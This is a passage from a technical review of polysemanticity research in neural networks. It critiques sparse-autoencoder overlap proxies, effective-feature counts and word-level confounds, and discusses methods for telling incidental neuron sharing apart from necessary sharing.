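How an SAE is trained can change an overlap measure as much as how the network is trained. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty to the SAE's weights without changing the network. They trained SAEs with 16,384 units on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, and measured overlap by mean absolute cosine, as the ablation study did. The chance level of this measure in 512 dimensions is 0.035.

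With 40 units active at a time, the penalty lowered the mean absolute cosine from 0.043 to 0.036, a 16% reduction, compared with an 11% reduction in MACS in the ablation study's main comparison. But the penalty hardly changed the overlap between working units. It left about 90% of all units dead, and the mean among the remaining units was 0.042, compared with 0.043 without the penalty. The remaining units did become more orthogonal when more units were active at a time. With 320 active, their mean was 0.028, below the chance level.

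The same experiments show that a measure can be stable across random seeds even when the dictionary it is computed from is not. Across three seeds, the mean absolute cosine had a standard deviation of at most 0.0002. Yet without the penalty, fewer than 2% of features recurred across seeds by Jedryszek and Crook's strictest criterion, which requires both encoder and decoder directions to match. With the penalty, about 35% of the surviving features did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of this improvement comes from having fewer units, but they did not compare the penalised SAEs with smaller ones trained without a penalty.

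SAEs tend to merge features that often occur together, which can also create overlap that the network doesn't have. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* calculates when merging lowers the error in a case with three orthogonal features, i, j and k, and an SAE with only two units. The SAE can represent j and k and leave out i, or it can replace the unit for j with a unit for "i plus j". The replacement avoids an error whenever i and j are both active, but causes one whenever j is active without i. Merging therefore gives a lower error if i is active in more than half of the cases in which j is active.

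The ablation study's SAE had twice as many units as there were features, so it didn't need to leave any features out. But its L1 penalty could still favour merging two features into one unit. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and are both active with strength 1. If each SAE unit's direction has length 1, representing the features with two separate units takes a total activation of 2, while a single unit pointing halfway between them needs only 1.41. With spare units, the SAE can keep separate units for features that appear alone and add merged units for common pairs. Each merged unit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its two features.

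The three correlated groups in the ablation study contain 7 pairs of features. A dictionary with one unit for each feature and one for each of these pairs would have a MACS of about 0.12 even if the network's own feature directions were orthogonal. Part of the measured overlap may therefore come from the researcher's choice of which features occur together.

### SAEs with random directions

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations made by adding up known feature directions. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 units and the correct average number of active units. They counted a feature as recovered if a dictionary direction had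 a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features; BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active units on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent.

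This test is demanding because the compressed-sensing formula np log(1/p) estimates that the equally frequent features need about 101 dimensions, and the activations have 100. But TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable in principle. The other types of autoencoder found different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues note that older theory predicts this, because many dictionaries can fit the same data unless strict conditions are met.

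They then compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One version kept all its dictionary directions at their random starting values. A second could move each direction only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value. A third kept the encoder random, so that training could not choose which patterns activate each unit. For BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units, the results were:

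| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of predicting a concept from one unit | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing SAE units can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The researchers also had a language model describe what activates each unit and tested how well the description predicted the unit's activity on new text. On this test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with directions kept near their starting values scored 0.88 (guessing would score 0.5). Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it.

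Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their restricted SAEs match trained ones. In their own significance tests, which used three seeds, the fully trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept prediction and 20 of 30 of causal editing. Completely random directions clearly hurt reconstruction and editing.

The version that came closest to the trained SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that starting value, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore still align these directions substantially with the network's features. A tighter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature. With that limit,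 explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68.

The frozen SAE shows most clearly the problem with using dictionary cosines to measure entanglement. Its directions don't depend on the network, so its MACS would be at chance for any network, entangled or not. Even so, it predicted concepts almost as well as a trained SAE. Trained SAEs could have the same problem if their directions barely move. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, most directions were still close to where they started after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

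### Counting effective features

Another approach is to ignore the angles between dictionary directions and estimate how many features a layer uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this from the activations of SAE units. They divide each unit's total activation over many inputs by the total for all units, which gives a share pᵢ, and calculate

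F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four equally active units give F = 4, but if one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues call F the number of effective features and say a layer is in superposition when F/m exceeds 1, where m is the number of neurons.

They checked the method on 100 copies of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features, 5 hidden dimensions and different levels of sparsity. The effective feature count measured through an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the toy models' weights. A simpler measure based on weight sizes worked on the toy models but failed on the SAEs.

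The high correlation shows that the method can rank toy models that differ greatly in sparsity, but not that its absolute counts are right. In a separate test on a small network, the count stopped growing with the size of the SAE dictionary when the SAE's L1 penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing as the SAE split features into finer pieces, and a very strong penalty suppressed the features altogether. The authors therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

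Two small tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one, provide more convincing evidence because Bereska and colleagues could check the method's predictions without an SAE. The method counted about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the networks below roughly that many dimensions, performance began to fall and then collapsed.

But even a perfect effective feature count (F) can't detect incidental polysemanticity. Dividing F by the number of neurons (m) shows whether a layer holds more features than neurons, and incidental polysemanticity occurs in layers that don't. In Lecomte and colleagues' layer with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons hold two features each. An SAE that found every feature would give 256 equally active units, so F/m would be exactly 1, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as no superposition. With 4,096 neurons, F/m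 would be 0.06 regardless of how many neurons were shared.

The distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction about dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. According to Bereska and colleagues, earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network stores each feature on several neurons so the feature survives when some are switched off. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, especially in narrow networks. Both can be true because copies of one feature take up neurons that could have held others, so a layer can have more mixed neurons but fewer features. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have represented fewer features because they had learned less of the task.

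The count also gave mixed results for training on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. In image classifiers, the count rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Toy models and classifiers may really respond differently, but the toy results are based on known features, while the classifier results depend on a new SAE for every network.

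### Measures based on eigenvalues

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) uses the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the neurons vary together, instead of SAEs. Its eigenvalues give the variance along m perpendicular directions, where m is the number of neurons. If a few eigenvalues account for most of the variance, many neurons carry the same information and the code is redundant.

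Eigenvalues do not change when the hidden space rotates, so they can't show whether neurons are polysemantic. A hidden space with m dimensions has only m eigenvalues, so they can't count more than m features either. Bereska and colleagues met the same limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to identify SAE features that always occur together.

In Lecomte and colleagues' layer, the eigenvalues would identify shared neurons only if we knew that all features were equally frequent. If each of the 256 features is active on a fraction p of inputs, there are about 128 eigenvalues near p for the neurons with one feature, 64 near 2p for the shared neurons and 64 near zero for the empty ones. But if frequencies can differ, an eigenvalue near 2p could just as well belong to a single feature that is active twice as often.

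### Neurons that respond to words

In language models, researchers often measure polysemanticity directly on neurons, by checking whether the same neuron responds to different meanings. This method doesn't need an SAE, but someone still has to decide which meanings are unrelated. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word.

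Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much shared words contribute to the similarity of neuron activations. They took 407 words with several meanings from a corpus in which people had labelled each word's meaning, and compared activations for pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In all nine language models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when sentences shared only a word than when they shared only a meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for sentences sharing only a word and 0.076 for those sharing only a meaning.

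Some of this similarity may come from the input, since a model starts with the same embedding for a word whatever it means. To control for this, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the excess similarity due to the word by the range between the most and least similar kinds of pair, then compared the result in the network's layers with the result for the input embeddings. A higher value in the layers would suggest that the effect doesn't come only from the input. But the embeddings had values of 0.71 to 0.88 across models, while the value in GPT-2, an early language model, fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. By their criterion, most of GPT-2's layers therefore show no sign of an effect beyond the input. A simpler explanation is that the word's identity enters with the input and fades as the model computes the word's meaning. Models that process text from left to right also can't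 use a clue that comes after the word.

The size of the resulting error in polysemanticity scores is also uncertain. For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs in this dataset shared a word. But the dataset consists of words with several meanings, so the figure would be lower in ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for neurons that reliably respond to a particular word, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 changed category. They consider this range a conservative lower bound.

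They found the same pattern in SAEs, where 18–36% of the units active for these words did not distinguish between their meanings. A dictionary four times as large gave almost the same percentages. Their main example, a unit that responds to 232 different words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, is less convincing. A unit that broad doesn't detect the form of any particular word, so its failure to separate meanings probably has another cause.

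The toy models in this literature have no words, so this confound doesn't affect them directly.

### Checks for a proxy

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still test whether a proxy behaves consistently. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proposes a test based on how much freedom an SAE has. If an SAE may use more active units and make larger errors, the lowest polysemanticity it can reach should be the same or lower. The paper therefore compares pairs of SAEs in which one is at least as sparse and accurate as the other, and counts how often a proxy contradicts this expectation by rating that one as less polysemantic. Random ratings would do so in 50% of pairs. For TopK SAEs trained on Gemma, the score based on written descriptions did so in 89% of pairs, and the best proxy, based on predicting concepts, did so in 35%.

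These results are less damning than they look, because the theory applies to the least polysemantic SAE possible at each level of sparsity and error. Real SAEs needn't be anywhere near that optimum. A badly trained SAE can be less sparse, less accurate and more polysemantic than another all at once, and a perfect measure would then fail the test. Four other checks are more direct:

1. **Known features.** Researchers can build layers in which they know the amount of sharing and see whether the proxy follows it. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, for example, one could choose starting weights that lead to 0, 16, 32 or 64 shared neurons and train an SAE on each layer.
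2. **A random baseline.** The proxy's value should differ clearly from its value for random directions in the dimensions that the activations actually occupy. It should also differ between a trained network and the same network before training. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found apparent features even in language models with random weights.
3. **Adequate reconstruction.** Each proxy value needs the explained variance of the SAE behind it, for every run and not just on average. A comparison between two networks is safest when their SAEs reconstruct equally well. Where the features are known, it also matters how many of them the SAE recovered, since explaining 71% of the variance was compatible with recovering less than a tenth of them.
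4. **Stability across seeds.** Training several SAEs on the same network separates variation in the SAE from variation in the network. Researchers should compare the dictionaries as well as the proxy's value, because the value can be almost constant while the directions change. They should also vary the dictionary size and sparsity. If this changes which of two training methods looks less entangled, the proxy can't tell us which one is.

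## Can avoidable sharing be recognised and removed, and does it occur in larger networks?

*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final state of a trained network is enough to distinguish incidental from necessary sharing, and which kind is more common in real networks. The first question is partly answerable in the toy model, where the experimenter knows the features.

### Telling the two kinds apart

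If the features that share a neuron are paired by chance, a second training run from different starting weights should produce different pairs. In a layer with 256 features and 256 neurons, each run has about 64 shared neurons, and the features can form 32,640 pairs, so two runs would have about 0.13 pairs in common on average.

Comparing seeds measures how much chance affects which features share a neuron, but not whether they had to share. If 256 equally important, independent features had to fit on 128 neurons, every neuron would hold two of them, and two runs would have only about 0.5 pairs in common even though the sharing was unavoidable. The same pair can also recur when sharing is avoidable. With weight decay, two features that always occur together tend to share a dimension even when another is free.

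The comparison must also match features between networks, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary and a feature may be spread over several of them. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla trained SAEs on toy models and compared the models through the SAE units instead of the neurons. This usually made the models look more alike, and image networks showed a similar increase. So two networks can represent similar features but arrange them differently over their neurons.

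Changing the width is more informative. Necessary sharing can end as soon as there is a neuron for every feature, whereas incidental sharing only falls as n²/4m. Suppose that each neuron can hold two features with opposite signs, and that features settle at random among the available places. For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Fewest possible shared neurons | Expected shared neurons | Avoidable |
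|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 192 | 64 | 85 | 21 |
| 256 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The row for 192 neurons extends the theory to layers that Lecomte and colleagues did not study, and shows how one layer could contain both kinds of sharing. About 21 neurons are empty, so about 21 of the 85 shared neurons could each have a feature moved to an empty one. Nothing determines which 21, so "avoidable" here describes the layer rather than any particular neuron.

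This test requires the number of features to stay the same as the layer widens. In a real network it may not, since even toy networks represent more features when they are wider. If the number of features grew in proportion to the width, the number of incidental collisions would rise with width instead of falling. The earlier decoder experiments avoided this problem by keeping the number of features fixed.

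The most direct test is to separate two features and see whether the loss changes. In the toy model, the experimenter can move one feature's weight from the shared neuron to an empty one. If only one feature is active at a time, the loss stays exactly the same. The number of neurons must stay fixed, because an extra neuron would also make room to separate features that had to share. In a real network, the experimenter would have to know which features share the neuron, find another neuron that does nothing useful, and rewire the next layer.

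In the toy model, the final weights show that sharing was avoidable, because the empty neurons are visible, but they don't show what caused it. A neuron with weights of 1 and −1 looks the same whether both features started with their largest weight there or one feature's largest weight moved there during training. To identify the cause, the experimenter needs the starting weights and preferably some checkpoints from training. In a real network, it is hard to tell from a single checkpoint even whether sharing was avoidable, since a neuron that looks unused may respond to a feature that is rare in the test data.

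### Splitting a shared neuron

The splitting method that Lecomte and colleagues suggest has four steps:

1. Duplicate the shared neuron.
2. Halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they send the next layer the same signal as before.
3. Add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights.
4. Train for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

The method is only a suggestion, and no one seems to have published a test of it. But we can work out what it should do in the toy model. That model uses the same weights for input and output, so each copy's weights must be divided by √2 instead. A neuron with weights of 1 and −1 becomes two neurons, each with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. The output is unchanged, but each feature now has a higher L1 penalty, so training concentrates it on one neuron again, and the noise determines which one.

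The two features don't interfere during this process, because their dot product stays negative or zero. Each one therefore ends up on one of the two copies independently, and half of the time they end up on the same one. In a layer with 64 shared neurons, the first attempt should separate about 32 pairs. Each failed attempt leaves an empty copy, which the experimenter can delete before trying again, and after six rounds about one pair should still share a neuron. An experimenter who knows the features can do better by strengthening one feature on the first copy and the other on the second.

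"A few more steps" may also be an underestimate. By the equations given earlier, if a feature's weights on the two copies initially differ by 0.02, the smaller weight disappears after a time of about 3/λ. The features originally settled in a time of order 1/λ, so each round could take at least as long as the original training. More noise would shorten each round.

Splitting still needs far fewer neurons than widening. A layer with 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons should have about 250 shared neurons, so splitting all of them temporarily adds 250 neurons. For n features, widening the layer until only one shared neuron remains on average takes n²/4 neurons in total, or 250,000 in this case. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* derives a similar requirement for the starting weights of sparse autoencoders. With at least n² units, or a million for 1,000 features, each feature very probably has a separate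 unit that strongly favours it from the start.

An experimenter who doesn't know which neurons are shared could split every neuron. Doing this once has no advantage over training a layer twice as wide, since both should leave about 125 shared neurons. But if the experimenter deletes the empty neurons after each split and repeats the process, the layer never needs more than 2,000 neurons, and about eight rounds should leave one shared neuron. Repeated splitting therefore needs fewer neurons than widening the layer, but takes more training.

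These estimates assume that only one feature is active at a time and that the L1 penalty stays in place during the extra training. In a network without such a penalty or some other winner-take-all process, there may be nothing to make the copies diverge.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) penalises sharing more directly, though in SAE units rather than in the network itself. The method keeps a combined representation of the inputs that have activated each unit, and adds a penalty to the loss when a new activating input is unlike the previous ones. This requires no list of features, but it requires a good measure of similarity, because a unit for one broad feature may also respond to very different inputs.

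### Pruning and dropout in networks with known features

Plettscher tested a different intervention, removing neurons. This was expected to increase sharing, since fewer neurons would have to represent the same features. The thesis contains two experiments with linear networks and four with ReLU networks, all trained on artificial data with known features.

In each experiment, Plettscher trained a network, ranked its hidden neurons by the mean absolute value of their input weights, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the smaller network. Plettscher repeated this at a range of pruning levels, up to about 70% of the parameters or slightly more, and measured the average derivative ratio described earlier. A second version of each network used dropout, which switched off each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 during training.

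| Experiment | Features | Hidden layers | Effect of heavy pruning | The same, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | 128, 32 | No clear change | Small decrease |
| Linear 2 | 64 | 256, 64, 64 | Increase of over 5%, erratic | Slight decrease |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | 64, 16, 16 | No clear change | No clear change |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | 128, 32 | Decrease of about 5% | Decrease of about 11% |
| ReLU 3 | 64 | 256, 64, 64 | Decrease | No clear trend |
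| ReLU 4 | 128 | 512, 128, 128 | Decrease | Decrease |

Plettscher calls the effect of pruning inconclusive, which seems right. The thesis does not report repeating the experiments with other random seeds, and the measure varied a lot between similar pruning levels. In the second linear experiment, it fell by about 7% when the pruned share rose from 16% to 18%. The measure also changed during training without any pruning. In the third ReLU experiment, it rose by about 6% without dropout and fell by about 19% with dropout.

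Plettscher suggests that sharing sometimes decreased because pruning removed the less relevant features along with their neurons. The loss of each pruned network would help test this, but the thesis gives losses only for the original networks.

The average number of features per neuron can also change when no feature has moved. In Lecomte and colleagues' layer, which has 256 features and 256 neurons, the average is one. Pruning by weight size would first remove the 64 empty neurons, raising the average to 1.33 without changing the remaining neurons. It would next remove neurons with one feature, because they have half the total input weight of shared neurons, so this kind of pruning is a poor remedy for incidental sharing.

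The results for dropout are just as mixed. Plettscher concludes that dropout hardly affects whether sharing rises or falls, but the third ReLU experiment is a clear exception. Because all of these networks receive their features through 5 or 10 inputs, much of their sharing is unavoidable, so they are unsuitable for measuring how much incidental sharing dropout adds or removes.

### Polysemantic neurons in larger networks

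*Incidental polysemanticity* trains only toy autoencoders. The abstract of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* mentions no measurements in networks trained for practical tasks and leaves such networks to future research.

Other researchers have found many polysemantic neurons in larger networks, but finding them doesn't show what caused them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron near the output responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. These neurons follow a ReLU, which rules out opposite-sign collisions like those in the toy model. If their polysemanticity is accidental, the next layer must use other neurons to tell each neuron's meanings apart.

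*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured sharing in the language model GPT-2 by selecting the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text. For IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But positive and negative reviews have a lot in common, so a neuron that responds to film titles, for example, would be in both selections without being polysemantic.

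*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provides better evidence that individual neurons matter in language models. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons identified compound words more accurately than the 50 best directions found after randomly mixing the axes. In every Pythia model the paper studied, the first neuron of layer 1 responded polysemantically to short word sequences. The polysemanticity there probably isn't just the result of an arbitrary rotation, but it may well be necessary, because a language has far more common word sequences than such a layer has neurons.

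### What happens during training

If incidental polysemanticity occurs in language models, some pairs of unrelated features should start sharing a neuron early in training and continue to share it. Studies of training have mostly looked instead at how individual neurons or SAE units become more selective.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) tracked the same hidden dimensions throughout the training of a 24-layer language model. One dimension gradually became selective for the word "work" in nearly all layers. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found a similar change in SAE features for words with several meanings. Early in training, each feature responded to its word regardless of meaning, and some later narrowed to the word's most prominent meaning.

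Neither result contradicts the collision account, which also predicts that each feature becomes concentrated on fewer neurons. The difference is in what happens to unrelated features that start on the same neuron, which one specialised dimension can't show. The TopK model would be good for studying this because it keeps only the largest activations, so its hidden units compete directly.

Ait Hou and Hwa cite a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues on how polysemanticity emerges and stabilises during training. The citation may be unreliable, because searches do not find the paper and the same bibliography gives the wrong co-authors and venue for the work on incidental polysemanticity.

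### Interference patterns shared by different models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that polysemanticity is not purely random. They used SAEs to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small that had unrelated meanings but interfered with each other. Interventions based on patterns shared by both models also predictably changed the outputs of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

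*Signal in the Noise* reports that interventions on SAE features initially had effects about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. The researchers suspected that many of the test cases had no effect in GPT-2-Small, so they preprocessed them, after which the gap narrowed to about tenfold.

Chance collisions would produce some shared patterns. Suppose that two models have the same 10,000 features, and that a random 1% of the roughly 50 million feature pairs interfere in each model, independently of the other. About 5,000 pairs would then interfere in both. But in a third model, these pairs would again interfere only 1% of the time, no more often than any others. Chance collisions therefore can't explain why shared patterns would predict the behaviour of larger models.

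Accidental collisions could explain some of this transfer if the data limits which pairs of features can collide. Training may break up collisions between features that often occur together and leave those between features that rarely do. Suppose that collisions can survive in only a tenth of all pairs, the same tenth in every model, and that 1% of all pairs interfere in each model. About 50,000 pairs would then interfere in both small models, and each of these would have a 10% chance of interfering in a third. The particular pairs that interfere in each model would still be random, but the patterns would transfer better than random ones.

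These calculations are inferences about the result, because Gong and colleagues compared finished models and did not trace interference back to the starting weights. The transfer could also have arisen without collisions or a lack of neurons, if the models learned similar associations from similar text or the SAEs merged the same common combinations of features. The interventions on the larger models did not use those models' internal activations, so they show similar behaviour but not that the same features share neurons. Training Pythia-70M several times on the same data, changing only the starting weights, would show which interference patterns depend on chance. Testing whether those patterns were avoidable would still require separating the features.
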